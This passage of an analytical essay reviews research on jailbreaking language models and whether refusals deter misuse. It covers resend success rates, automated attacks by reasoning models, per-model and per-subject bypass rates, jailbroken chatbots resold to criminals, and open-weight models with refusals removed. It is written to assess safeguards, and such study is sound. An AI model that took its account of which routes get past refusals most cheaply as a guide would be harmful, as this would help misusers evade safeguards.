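None of these figures measures how well GPT-5.6 refuses harmful requests. GPT-Red also practised jailbreaks, but Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that it trained less on them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which documents the August update of the model, contains the nearest thing to a before-and-after comparison. OpenAI tested the models without the classifiers that normally protect them, using attackers that adapt and escalate over a conversation. The updated models performed "comparably to recent predecessors", with no sign of a jump like the one from 5.2% to 95.9%. But OpenAI treats the test as only a rough indication, and the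 predecessors had themselves trained against earlier versions of GPT-Red, so the comparison can't isolate GPT-Red's contribution.

Jailbreaks may be harder to prevent through training than prompt injections. A prompt injection breaks a fairly clear rule about whose instructions count, and a model can follow that rule without judging whether the instructions are harmful. A jailbreak usually comes from the user the model is meant to help, so the model can't use such a rule to decide whether to refuse.

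### Whether the answers are any good

An attacker who gets past a refusal may still receive nothing useful. Many tests would count this as a success because they check only whether the model refused, or use another model to judge the answer. Biroli had people review 500 answers without knowing how two automated judges had rated them. The reviewers found that only 14% of the answers one judge had counted as jailbreaks were harmful, compared with 79% for the other judge. About 3% of the answers that both judges had rated safe were also harmful.

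Even when a jailbreak gets a model to give a harmful answer, that answer may be worse than the model could have given. Souly and colleagues found signs of this in 2024 while working on StrongREJECT, a benchmark for jailbreaks. Models scored lower on ordinary exam questions on general subjects when the researchers applied jailbreaks to the questions.

Nikolić and colleagues set out to measure the loss properly. It takes an expert to tell whether instructions for a bomb are any good, and outsiders rarely have an unguarded version of the same model for comparison. They avoided both problems by making models refuse questions with known answers, mainly in maths and biology, and trying eight jailbreaks on them. They defined the "jailbreak tax" as the share of the original accuracy that a successful jailbreak destroys:

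tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy

The tax, meaning the share of a model's accuracy lost to an attack, ranged from almost nothing to 92%. At 92%, a model that originally solved 93.9% of the problems would solve under 8%. The attacks that altered the wording of a request most heavily tended to reduce accuracy most. Many-shot jailbreaking and fine-tuning reduced it little, which is further evidence that the models had the knowledge all along. An attack's tax had no clear connection to how often it got past the refusals. The tax was no lower for larger models and no higher for harder problems.

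These refusals were artificial, so Nikolić and colleagues also tested the built-in refusals of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. They reworded maths problems to involve harmful subjects until the model refused 92.8% of them. Two of the jailbreaks then got answers more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%.

A loss of that size can do more damage over a long task, because errors add up. If an unguarded model gets each step of a ten-step project right 95% of the time, it has a 60% chance of getting all ten right. A 26% loss lowers the accuracy of each step to about 70%, and the chance of ten correct steps to 3%. This assumes that the attacker can't spot and fix mistakes. It also assumes that accuracy falls as much on real harmful tasks as on maths problems, which is far from certain. Nikolić and colleagues point out that AgentHarm, a benchmark in which models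 carry out harmful tasks using software tools, showed little loss of ability, although its creators tried only one jailbreak.

The loss of answer quality after a jailbreak probably hurts novices most. An expert may notice a flaw in an answer and correct it, or try a different jailbreak and compare the results, while a novice may not realize that anything is wrong. Refusal training can therefore hinder a determined novice even after he has bypassed it, a benefit that the bypass rate doesn't measure. The size of this benefit depends on how easily he can check the answer. He can find out in seconds that code doesn't run, but a mistake in a laboratory procedure might set him back weeks.

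## What ordinary users do after a refusal

Most evidence about jailbreaks comes from researchers trying to break a model, or from programs that retry automatically. An ordinary user may just close the window after a refusal. AI companies can see how often that happens, but they keep nearly all of this data private, so outsiders depend on a few public collections of conversations. One of them, WildChat, holds 4.8 million conversations with ChatGPT models from GPT-3.5 to o1-mini. Its users got free access in return for letting researchers publish what they typed.

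### Asking again

*The Garden of Forking Prompts* (Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues, 2026) used WildChat to study how people revise their requests for stories. The study found 275,635 such requests, 43.5% of them explicit, which mostly means sexual. The models refused about 23% of the explicit requests and 1.9% of the others. Sexual fiction is therefore one of the few subjects on which outsiders can see what many ordinary people type after a refusal.

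The team grouped similarly worded requests and linked each one to the earlier request it most resembled, even across conversations. Among sensitive requests, 17% of those that followed a refusal repeated the same text within two hours, compared with 8% of those that followed an answer. People often ask for the same story twice because they want another version, so perhaps half of the resends after a refusal would have happened anyway. For the average user, about 36% of the resends after a refusal were answered.

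Users had more success resending a refused request in a new conversation than in the same one. Among those who tried both, the success rates were 28% and 7%, probably because a model tends to stay consistent with a refusal that is still in its context.

The 17% is a share of the requests that came next after a refusal, not of the people refused, so it doesn't count anyone who got a refusal and left. The linked groups also leave out 68,271 requests that resembled no other, including any from people who asked once and gave up. On the other hand, a person who softened a phrase and asked again doesn't count as resending. The share of people who retry could therefore be well below or well above 17%.

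Persistence makes a large difference even without any skill. Suppose that after each refusal a person resends the request with probability r, and that each resend works with probability p. The chance b that they eventually get an answer is

b = rp / (1 − r(1 − p))

| Chance of resending after each refusal (r) | Gets an answer if p is 7% | Gets an answer if p is 36% |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 1% | 7% |
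| 50% | 7% | 26% |
| 90% | 39% | 76% |

The values of p come from WildChat, but the rest of the calculation is illustrative. Like the earlier formula for repeated tries, it treats every try as independent, which overstates a persistent user's chance of success.

Sexual fiction is an imperfect guide to dangerous requests. If a model refuses to write a story and then writes it an hour later, the story was probably a borderline case. A request for help with a nerve agent should be a much clearer case for refusal, so resending it should work less often. Newer models may also be more consistent about what they refuse than the models in WildChat were.

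The users' motives differ too. Writing erotica is usually legal, and people who request it want the story for its own sake. When Deshmukh and colleagues compared longer chains of revisions by the same users, the explicit chains were 1.78 times as large as the others. They were still 1.54 times as large when the models hadn't refused anything, so much of the persistence came from interest in the subject. Someone idly wondering about a crime may give up much sooner, and someone with a grudge may persist longer.

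The sample is also unusual. Deshmukh and colleagues suggest that WildChat's users may be more technically able than most people, or more eager to hide forbidden requests. They excluded requests of fewer than 20 words, though a casual misuser's request may well be short.

In 83.1% of the groups that contained a jailbreak, the first jailbreak came in the first request. The team concluded that people typically use jailbreaks from the start rather than in reaction to a refusal. The figure may be partly an artefact of the method. If a user gets a refusal and then puts a long jailbreak in front of the request, the wording may change so much that the method treats it as the start of a new group. If the conclusion is right, many users of jailbreaks never experience the friction of a refusal, because they arrive with something they expect to work.

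### How elaborate ordinary jailbreaks are

If getting past a refusal took much ingenuity, jailbreaks should look different from normal conversation. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) tests for such a difference in 2.2 million conversations from six public collections, including an earlier version of WildChat and records from two events where hackers attacked chatbots.

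The researchers used software that scores text for toxicity from 0 to 1. They counted a conversation as a jailbreak attempt if the user's side scored above 0.5, and as a successful one if the model's side did too. They found 110,229 attempts, about a third of them successful. They then compared samples of these attempts with normal conversations on twelve measures, such as length, readability, variety of vocabulary and how far a computer could compress the text.

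The differences were tiny. Creo and colleagues measured them with Cliff's delta, the chance that a random item from one group scores higher than a random item from the other, minus the chance that it scores lower. Zero means no difference, and 1 or −1 means complete separation. The average was 0.016. The largest was 0.20, for length, so a random message from a successful jailbreak was longer than one from a normal conversation about 60% of the time. Creo and colleagues inferred that ordinary users are "stuck" at a certain level of complexity, and that developers face a manageable problem instead of an endless arms race.

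The labels don't support a conclusion that strong. A conversation counts as a failed jailbreak if a user insults a chatbot and it replies politely, but as normal if a user politely asks how to poison someone and gets a polite, accurate answer. Creo and colleagues deliberately ignored intent because it is hard to measure reliably. As a result, the comparison may be largely between crude language and everything else, and there is little reason to expect crude messages to be especially complex.

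Complex text is also a poor measure of effort, since anyone can paste in a long jailbreak that somebody else wrote. The WildChat resends suggest that users may have kept their prompts simple because repeating a request often worked. Ordinary users' simple prompts are weak evidence of what committed criminals do, and recovered logs of those criminals' own prompts are better evidence.

In WildChat, the models' replies became less toxic in June 2023 (delta = −0.217) and mostly stayed that way. A random reply from after the change was less toxic than one from before it about 61% of the time. Creo and colleagues attribute the drop to updates to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The users' messages hardly changed in toxicity or complexity. If most users had responded to the stricter models with elaborate jailbreaks, their messages should have become more complex. This second finding is more reliable than the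 first because the flaws in the measure apply equally before and after the update.

This modestly supports the view that better training works on ordinary people. But a less toxic reply can still be dangerous. Users who left for a more permissive model would also be missing from the data, and the averages would barely change if one user in a thousand began trying much harder.

### How a refusal feels

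The wording of a refusal might affect whether people accept it. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 people in the United States to imagine making eight requests each, four with an innocent motive and four with a harmful one. One request was for classic jokes, either for a coffee-table book or to turn against a particular group. The participants then rated a prewritten reply.

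Some replies were flat refusals, and others gave a reason or offered a safer alternative. A further kind, which the team calls partial compliance, gave vague general information without saying no. Participants liked full answers best, whatever their assigned motive. Partial compliance came next, and it lowered positive ratings, including willingness to use the chatbot again, less than half as much as a flat refusal did.

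Participants who played a user with a harmful motive reacted worse to refusals than those who played a user with an innocent one. They still preferred partial compliance to other ways of withholding an answer, but by a smaller margin.

These are opinions, and the experiment didn't measure what people would do next, since participants couldn't rephrase the request or open another chatbot. Zheng and colleagues also couldn't check that participants stayed in role. Even the rating for future use is ambiguous, because a misuser who doesn't want to use a chatbot again may have dropped his plan or gone to a competitor. A vague answer could plausibly end more attempts than a flat no, since the person may not notice that anything is missing. But it could just as plausibly keep him talking and give him more chances to extract the rest.

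Developers may have little experience with partial compliance, the gentler approach. It was less common than other kinds of refusal in the nine models tested, and reward models often ranked it below all the others.

### Warnings that people can click past

Better evidence about what people do comes from experiments outside AI, on people who didn't know they were being watched. Jeremy Prichard, a criminal law professor at the University of Tasmania, and his colleagues built a working fitness website for young men and placed fake advertisements for pornography on it. Some visitors who clicked on an advertisement went straight to the entrance page of the supposed pornography site. Others, chosen at random, first saw a full-screen warning that they could dismiss with a click. The researchers recorded who then tried to enter. For legal and ethical reasons, they used other sexual material in place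 of images of child abuse.

*Effects of automated messages on internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2022) reports the first trial, and *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues, 2022) reports the second. *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (2024) reports a third, which also tested warnings that pointed people towards help.

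| What the fake site offered | Visitors in the trial | Tried to enter without a warning | Tried to enter after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Barely legal" pornography, first trial | 419 | 73% | About 50%, for warnings about police or the law |
| Free pornography for uploading a sexual picture of a woman | 528 | 60% | 43% with text, 38% with text and animation |
| "Barely legal" pornography, later trial | 474 | About 75% | 35% to 47%, depending on the warning |

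In the trial about uploading pictures, the text warning reduced the share of people who tried to enter by 28%. The odds of giving up were 1.98 times as high with the warning as without it (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 3.24), so the true effect could be fairly small or very large. The animation made no statistically significant difference.

In the same trial, 98 of the 177 visitors who saw the text warning clicked past it, and 78% of those 98 then tried to enter, compared with 64% of visitors who reached the entrance page without any warning. The warning seems to have turned away the less motivated visitors, and refusals probably have the same effect on users.

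CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's guide to crime-prevention research, rates the warnings "Effective" on the strength of the first two trials. It also notes that the trials measured only whether a visitor clicked one button. They can't show whether people returned the next day or found a real site instead. The picture-uploading trial had no group that had to click through an extra page without a warning, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect came from the message rather than the interruption.

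Visitors could get past the warning in a second or two, about as quickly as someone can resend a refused prompt, and many still turned back. So an obstacle doesn't have to be difficult to stop people who are acting on impulse. But the warnings mentioned arrest or the criminal law, while most refusals carry no threat. Refusals have the advantage of withholding the answer, whereas the warnings let visitors continue.

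### Repeated warnings on a real site

Pornhub provides a closer parallel to a refused prompt. Since February 2021, it has shown users in the United Kingdom a warning when their search suggests an interest in child abuse images. Like a refusal, the warning responds to the wording of a request, and the user can immediately type another one. In March 2022, Pornhub added a simple chatbot that offered confidential help. *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) examined a year of data.

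Nearly 2.2 million sessions triggered a warning during that year, and almost 82% of them triggered only one. In 5,637 sessions, about one in 400, users carried on as if the warnings made no difference. Scanlan and colleagues call the first group "desist" and the second "persist".

The 82% is not a success rate. Many of those people might have made only one such search even without a warning, and no data exist from before the warnings began. The figure also counts sessions, which the site tracked with a browser cookie, so someone who opened a private window would be counted as a new session.

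Turning the chatbot off for about a month gave a slightly better test of its effect. In July 2022, with the chatbot running, 0.080% of searches triggered a warning. In July 2023, with only the written warning left, 0.088% did. The difference is consistent with the chatbot deterring some searches, but the site had reworded the warning twice in the preceding two months, and the two periods were a year apart.

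People who arrived looking for illegal material often stayed to watch legal videos, so the site offered them a substitute. Scanlan and colleagues couldn't tell whether any visitors later searched elsewhere. A chatbot can sometimes offer a substitute too, such as a villain's speech without the working instructions, but that won't satisfy a user who needs the instructions.

### Closing services that sell attacks

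Warnings and refusals interrupt a single request, while police action against DDoS-for-hire services shows what happens when the supplier disappears. These services, also called booters, flood a website or home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. They typically cost $10 to $20 a month and require little technical skill. Many of the targets are people playing online games, so many of the customers are probably casual misusers.

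Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, modelled the weekly number of attacks from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for the rising trend and seasonal changes. They found five periods when attacks fell well below what the model predicted, and each closely matched a known event.

| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| The forum HackForums closes its booter market, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
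| Sentencing in the case of the booter vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police take down the booter Webstresser, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing over the Mirai attack software, and other actions, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
| The FBI seizes 15 web addresses and announces three arrests, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |

Other well-publicised court cases had no visible effect. The study has no control group. Police action can also provoke people as well as deter them. Attacks on targets in the Netherlands more than doubled after Dutch police led the takedown of Webstresser, and Collier and colleagues attribute the increase to revenge on the police.

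Later operations did no better. A wave of takedowns in December 2022 cut the number of attacks by 20% to 40%, but it had recovered about six weeks later, according to *Taking Down Booters*, a post on the security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper. Another wave in May 2023 had almost no measurable effect. The two biggest services survived both waves.

The intervention most like a refusal, and one of the mildest, was an advertising campaign by Britain's National Crime Agency. From December 2017 to June 2018, the agency bought Google advertisements telling young people who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets had grown throughout 2017 but stopped growing during the campaign, while attacks on American targets grew faster than before. The British figures stayed flat until August and then jumped. This wasn't a randomised trial, but the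 United States is a reasonable comparison because the two countries share a language and many of the same online communities. The result suggests that a warning shown when people are tempted can work across a whole population for at least a few months.

### Whether people go elsewhere

Guerette and Bowers reviewed crime-prevention projects in 2009 and found that displacement, or offending elsewhere after meeting an obstacle, was the exception. They also looked for the opposite effect, diffusion of benefits, in which a measure reduces crime that it didn't target.

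Closures in the booter market have sometimes moved attacks to other services and sometimes reduced them for a while. When several services went offline in March 2018, others absorbed their customers and the total number of attacks held steady. After the FBI closed two of the three largest services that December, the third ended up with about 60% of the market, but the market as a whole stayed smaller until March 2019. Collier and colleagues believe that services were also moving to types of attack that the study's main sensors didn't detect, so the data may miss some displacement.

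The most striking example of people giving up involves payment. Collier and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of vDOS, which lost the ability to take PayPal and asked for Bitcoin instead. Only 11% of the customers who had paid by PayPal switched. Some of the others may have gone to a rival or lost interest for unrelated reasons, but the service seems to have lost most of its existing customers because of a moderate inconvenience.

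Low rates of displacement in other kinds of crime don't justify assuming that few users will take a refused prompt elsewhere, because those rates partly reflect how much trouble it is to move. Learning to pay in Bitcoin might take an evening, and a customer who tries an unfamiliar booter risks losing his money. Opening a second chatbot takes a few seconds and often costs nothing.

Trying the same chatbot again is easier still. If each resend in a new conversation had a 28% chance of working, as it did for some WildChat users, a person would need between three and four tries on average, or less than a minute at 15 seconds each. A real user would often need longer, and a dangerous request might never get through. But a user who succeeds on the fourth try has had hardly any time to lose interest or calm down, compared with the days a customer may have after a booter vanishes.

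## Automated attacks, resold access and uncensored models

Resending a refused prompt takes no skill, but it works best on borderline requests that the model might have answered the first time. Getting an answer to a clearly dangerous request has usually taken skill at jailbreaking or a lot of patience. A person with neither can now have another AI model do the jailbreaking, buy access from someone who has already done it, or use an open-weight model that doesn't refuse.

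The sale of jailbreaks seems to greatly weaken the assumption behind the argument from friction, that people who can get past a refusal could usually do the harm anyway. Someone who pays $13 for a chatbot that answers everything may not be able to do the harm without it.

### Models that attack other models

In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) instructed four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, to get harmful answers from nine other models. After the initial instructions, each attacker conversed with its target for up to ten turns without human help. The team used 70 harmful requests and had other models grade how harmful the answers were, with 5 the most harmful.

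When the team sent the requests directly to the targets, each target gave grade 5 answers to at most three of the 70 (about 4%). When the reasoning models attacked, 68 of the 70 requests (97%) got a grade 5 answer in at least one pairing of attacker and target.

Four attackers and nine targets make 36 pairings, so each request had 36 chances to succeed. If every pairing had an independent 10% chance of success, 98% of requests would succeed in at least one pairing. Results varied widely between individual targets, each of which faced all four attackers.

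| Target | Requests that got a grade 5 answer |
|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33% |
| o4-mini | 34% |
| GPT-4o | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% |

The pooled figure overstates the danger from Claude 4 Sonnet by a factor of 34. It better reflects what a person could get by trying every model on the list. In the earlier formula's terms, it mixes a model's bypass rate with the substitution rate created by its competitors.

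The results also depended on the attacking model, and a novice who picked the wrong one in 2025 would mostly have failed. DeepSeek-R1 got a grade 5 answer from at least one target on 90% of the requests. Qwen3 235B did so on 13%, largely because it kept revealing its plans to the target. An attacker without reasoning abilities got four such answers out of 900. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes refused to continue after identifying its success as a jailbreak.

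Hagendorff and colleagues also found a simple partial defence. They added the same reminder to every message a target received, telling it to refuse, and only five of 900 attacking messages then drew a grade 5 answer. The test covered ten requests and one attacker, and it did not establish how many harmless requests the reminder would block.

All of those models are now old. Franco (2026) ran automated attacks on three newer Anthropic models, using 7,826 harmful requests, in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*. An answer counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated it harmful.

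| Type of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker revises the request after seeing replies (strongest version) | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Attacker rewrites the request once | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed disguises that anyone can copy | 0.2% | 0.04% | Not tested |

In the last row, copying a well-known jailbreak worked 97 times in roughly 94,000 attempts on two models. That is encouraging for deterring casual misusers, since copying a jailbreak takes about the least effort possible. An attacker that could adapt did much better and usually succeeded within its first two rounds of revision, so a program that gave up quickly would miss few successes.

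Fable 5.1 was newer than Fable 5 but less resistant overall. Franco used a different attacker against it, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Claude 4 Sonnet's 3% comes from a study with different requests, attackers and judges, so comparing it with Franco's results doesn't show that Anthropic's models have got worse. Franco's requests ranged from malware to copyright infringement and medical advice, so some successful attacks would do little harm.

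The results also depend on how many of the five judges must agree that an attack succeeded. With the first two types of attack combined, success rates ranged from 2.7% for Fable 5 to 8.2% for Fable 5.1. The range fell to 0.8% to 4.1% if all five judges had to agree, and rose to 4.5% to 10.4% if one was enough.

The results behind these averages differ widely by subject. Attempts about phishing and ransomware succeeded 27% of the time against Opus 4.8, but almost never against either Fable model. Attempts about psychological manipulation succeeded 46% of the time against Fable 5.1. A person with a particular harm in mind could therefore succeed much more often than average by trying several models, including older ones.

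No human expert took part in Franco's attacks, but somebody still had to set up the software and pay for the messages. Franco abandoned one set of attacks on Fable 5.1 after the project ran out of credit. Cost is a smaller obstacle for a misuser, who has perhaps a dozen questions rather than thousands. Jailbroken answers can also be worse than normal ones. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found an average loss of 33% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but under 8% for the stronger Opus 4.6.

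Automated jailbreaking also requires an attacking model that won't refuse the task. Franco used open-weight models of around 30 billion parameters whose refusals someone had already removed. A person who has such a model may not need to jailbreak another one, because it will answer most questions itself. Automated jailbreaking is most useful to people who want something that only a more capable commercial model can provide.

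### Buying access to a jailbroken model

Someone who can't run an attack can pay for the result. Kriminal.ai is a chatbot that its operators advertise to criminals as having "No filters, no guardrails". It has an ordinary website that anyone can find through Google. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime*, an investigation published in August 2026, found that the operators rented Grok, xAI's commercial model, attached a jailbreak to every customer's message and sold the answers.

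The evidence for this is fairly good. ThreatDown, a security company, found Grok listed as the main model in the website's code, and when its researchers asked the chatbot what it was, it named Grok. The code also lists Anthropic's Claude for long documents. In *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*, Todd notes that the link to Claude is weaker because the chatbot didn't confirm it and the code doesn't show how the operators got access.

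Kriminal has a limited free plan. Its paid plans run from $12.99 a month for about 200 messages to $99 for about 1,800, or five to seven cents a message, and customers can pay in cryptocurrency. They don't need to find a jailbreak or even know what one is.

ThreatDown overstates the danger when it describes the service as putting frontier AI in the hands of anyone, whatever their skill. The code lists versions of Grok 3, and the chatbot called itself Grok 4. Both models date from 2025, so neither was near the frontier by August 2026. A customer who gets malicious code also has to know how to use it.

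The site claimed more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages. Nobody has verified these numbers, and the operators have a reason to inflate them. If they are accurate, users averaged about eight messages each, a tiny fraction of what even the cheapest paid plan includes, which looks more like curiosity than steady criminal use.

Kriminal's business depends on xAI, which doesn't want it as a customer and could close its account or train its models to resist the jailbreak. Kriminal would then have to find another way in. ThreatDown still expects such services to be hard to remove. The hosting company sees web traffic, the payment company sees a payment and the AI company sees requests, so none can easily recognise the whole operation.

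Resellers were using the same method well before Kriminal. Hackread's *WormGPT Makes a Comeback Using Jailbroken Grok and Mixtral Models* describes two chatbots sold by subscription over Telegram. One, advertised in October 2024, ran on the open-weight model Mixtral, and the other, advertised in February 2025, ran on Grok. Eighteen months later Kriminal was still reselling Grok, so any steps xAI took in the meantime hadn't stopped the resale.

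Other sellers were running scams. Cisco Talos' *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models* describes how the company's researchers tried to buy FraudGPT, a criminal chatbot. The seller asked them for a further cryptocurrency payment to get past the login page, and they concluded that he had no working product. Several other people said he had cheated them too. A rival, DarkestGPT, charged 0.0015 bitcoin a month, or $150 at $100,000 per bitcoin, so paying a fraudulent seller could be fairly expensive.

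Fraud of this kind makes a working chatbot even harder to buy, since a cheated buyer can't easily go to the police. If half the sellers were frauds and a buyer could tell only by paying, he would have to pay two sellers on average to get a working chatbot. Many casual buyers would probably stop after the first loss. Experienced criminals are likely to know which sellers to trust, so the fraud deters novices most.

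It applies less to companies that trade openly. Even in the underground market, some sellers claim a legitimate purpose. The creator of Xanthorox, a chatbot advertised on darknet forums since February 2025, says it is for security research and threatens to ban users who write phishing campaigns, according to Trend Micro's *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*. *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* (Mills, 2026) describes a more conventional business, which since September 2026 has offered subscriptions to open-weight models with their refusals permanently removed.

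That company markets to security testers, content moderation teams and defence contractors, who can have good reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse. Its home page, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, offers a version of GLM-5.3, one of the strongest open-weight models, and promises that by default the company keeps no record of what customers send. Unlike Kriminal, the company doesn't rely on a jailbreak that another company could fix. A customer who intends harm gets a better product than Kriminal's for about the same price, with much less risk of being cheated.

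Buyers seem to use these services for fairly mundane tasks. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) finds that criminals mainly use AI to speed up routine work, such as drafting phishing messages, and have been slower than expected to adopt autonomous hacking systems.

### Open-weight models as substitutes

The subscription services are possible because open-weight models have become good. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in July 2026, estimates that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models in cybersecurity by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

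Other estimates are close to this. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated a Chinese model released in June 2026 in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). It found the model about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that the overall gap averaged four months in early 2026. Its *Open-weight models* reported that the newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity in October.

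Such figures may slightly understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. When the leading models are improving quickly, a lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported in August that Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, was well behind the top American systems at exploiting software flaws.

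GLM-5.3 came closer to the abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, a model to which Anthropic had restricted access in April 2026 because it could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared the two for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. In a test that asked for complete attacks on known flaws in a web browser's code, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026). Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3, and has an interest in making open releases look dangerous, but the estimates from AISI and Epoch AI also show a gap of only months.

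How much the gap between closed and open models matters depends on the harm. A bully who wants fifty cruel messages doesn't need the best model available, and an open-weight model from two years ago would do. But refusals in a closed model can delay people whose plans need abilities that only the newest models have. Suppose an open model matches a closed one after six months, and people use the closed one for eighteen. If attempts come at a steady rate and every misuser switches as soon as he can, refusals in the closed model prevent harm only during the first third of that time.

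AISI similarly says that defenders can repair their systems in the months before an open model catches up. It also warns against applying its cybersecurity results to other fields.

Open-weight models usually come with refusals, but these are weak. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but AISI got past these refusals with a few repeated attempts. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's refusals altogether at about $1,200.

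Most people would never need to pay that, because they can download a model that someone else has already converted. A $1,200 conversion downloaded by a thousand people costs $1.20 per person. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, hosted more than 6,500 models whose uploaders had tagged them as uncensored or something similar. That count doesn't measure how many people use these models or how good they are, and it can include several versions of the same model.

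Hugging Face prohibits models designed for gaining unauthorised access or writing malicious code. In October it removed a version of GLM-5.3 that the uploader had labelled as being for offensive cyberattacks. Other versions by the same uploader remained, including one that supposedly refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. The policy is hard to apply because a model without refusals isn't necessarily designed for crime. The developer of one tool for removing refusals told Stokel-Walker that it merely turns a model into "an answering machine".

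Hardware is harder to overcome. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Even compressed to four bits per parameter, it needs 160 gigabytes of memory, several times what a good gaming computer's graphics card holds. An eight-billion-parameter model compressed the same way needs about four gigabytes and runs on an ordinary laptop, but is far less capable. A person at home therefore has to accept a weaker model, rent a server and learn to use it, or pay a company that hosts the large one.

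Renting an open model has become cheap. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack on a company network, using 100 million tokens, would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices. The same attack would cost about $85 with the closed models in the comparison. DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far into the network, so its lower price partly reflects weaker performance.

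By October 6, more than a month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's parameters, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) credits this observation to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thinks it weakens the case for banning open models. It is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but a month is a short time to plan and carry out an attack, and a privately run model leaves no log for investigators to find.

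### How much the remaining friction filters

A defender of refusal training can reply that the alternatives are still a nuisance to use. A person who wants to misuse a chatbot has to learn that they exist, choose one, and pay for it or install it. He may lose his money or get a worse answer. The warning experiments suggest that even small obstacles stop a lot of people. Kriminal's paying customers need cryptocurrency, and most PayPal customers of the attack service vDOS never switched to it.

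For casual misusers, this reply seems right. Nearly all of them encounter refusals in an app they already use, and 6,500 uncensored models elsewhere don't help someone who has never heard of Hugging Face. If the popular chatbots stopped refusing, these people would get their answers with no effort. The same reasoning favours keeping uncensored models off the most convenient platforms, even though a determined person could make one. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that there is a difference between criminals removing safeguards for themselves and a platform making the results available to everyone.

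But the remaining obstacles deter unmotivated people much more than unskilled ones. A subscription costs a skilled criminal and a beginner the same $20. Removing the refusals from GLM-5.3 would cost 4% of the novice's $30,000 budget in the safety case described earlier.

The effort needed to get around refusals may also fall faster than people's motivation to do so. Opening an account with a company that operates openly and looks reputable is easier than finding an honest seller on a criminal forum, and hosted versions of new open-weight models can appear within weeks. Lawfare published an argument in July 2026 that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle", and that governments should do more to secure computer systems. That is plausible for determined attackers over several years, but it is a poor reason to give up on refusals for everyone else.

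A determined novice who needs something that only the newest closed models can do must wait for an open model to catch up or attack one of the better-defended systems. The simple techniques that worked on GLM-5.3 failed in Fasano and colleagues' tests on Claude models with their safeguards in place. Those safeguards include more than refusal training, so we can't tell from this result how long the training alone would have resisted the attacks.

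## Sexual images and planned violence

Making a fake sexual picture of a real person takes no technical skill, and planning a shooting takes little. Neither requires the newest AI model. The two harms differ mainly in how many people will try. Users can produce millions of pictures within days if each takes a moment, while very few people ever try to attack a crowd. In the earlier formula, n is huge for sexual images, while planned violence has a tiny n and a huge v.

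### The Grok image episode

Popular AI products nearly always have restrictions, so it is hard to know what they would do without them. The social network X was an exception in the winter of 2025–26. Its users could reply to someone's photo and ask xAI's Grok to alter it, and Grok would post the result publicly. Starting in late December, people asked it in enormous numbers to show women and children undressed, in bikinis or in sexual poses.

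The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok in nine days and conservatively estimated that at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British campaign group, used AI to help sort a random sample of 20,000 images from about 4.6 million over an 11-day period. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, 12,995 of the sample, or 65%, were sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million.

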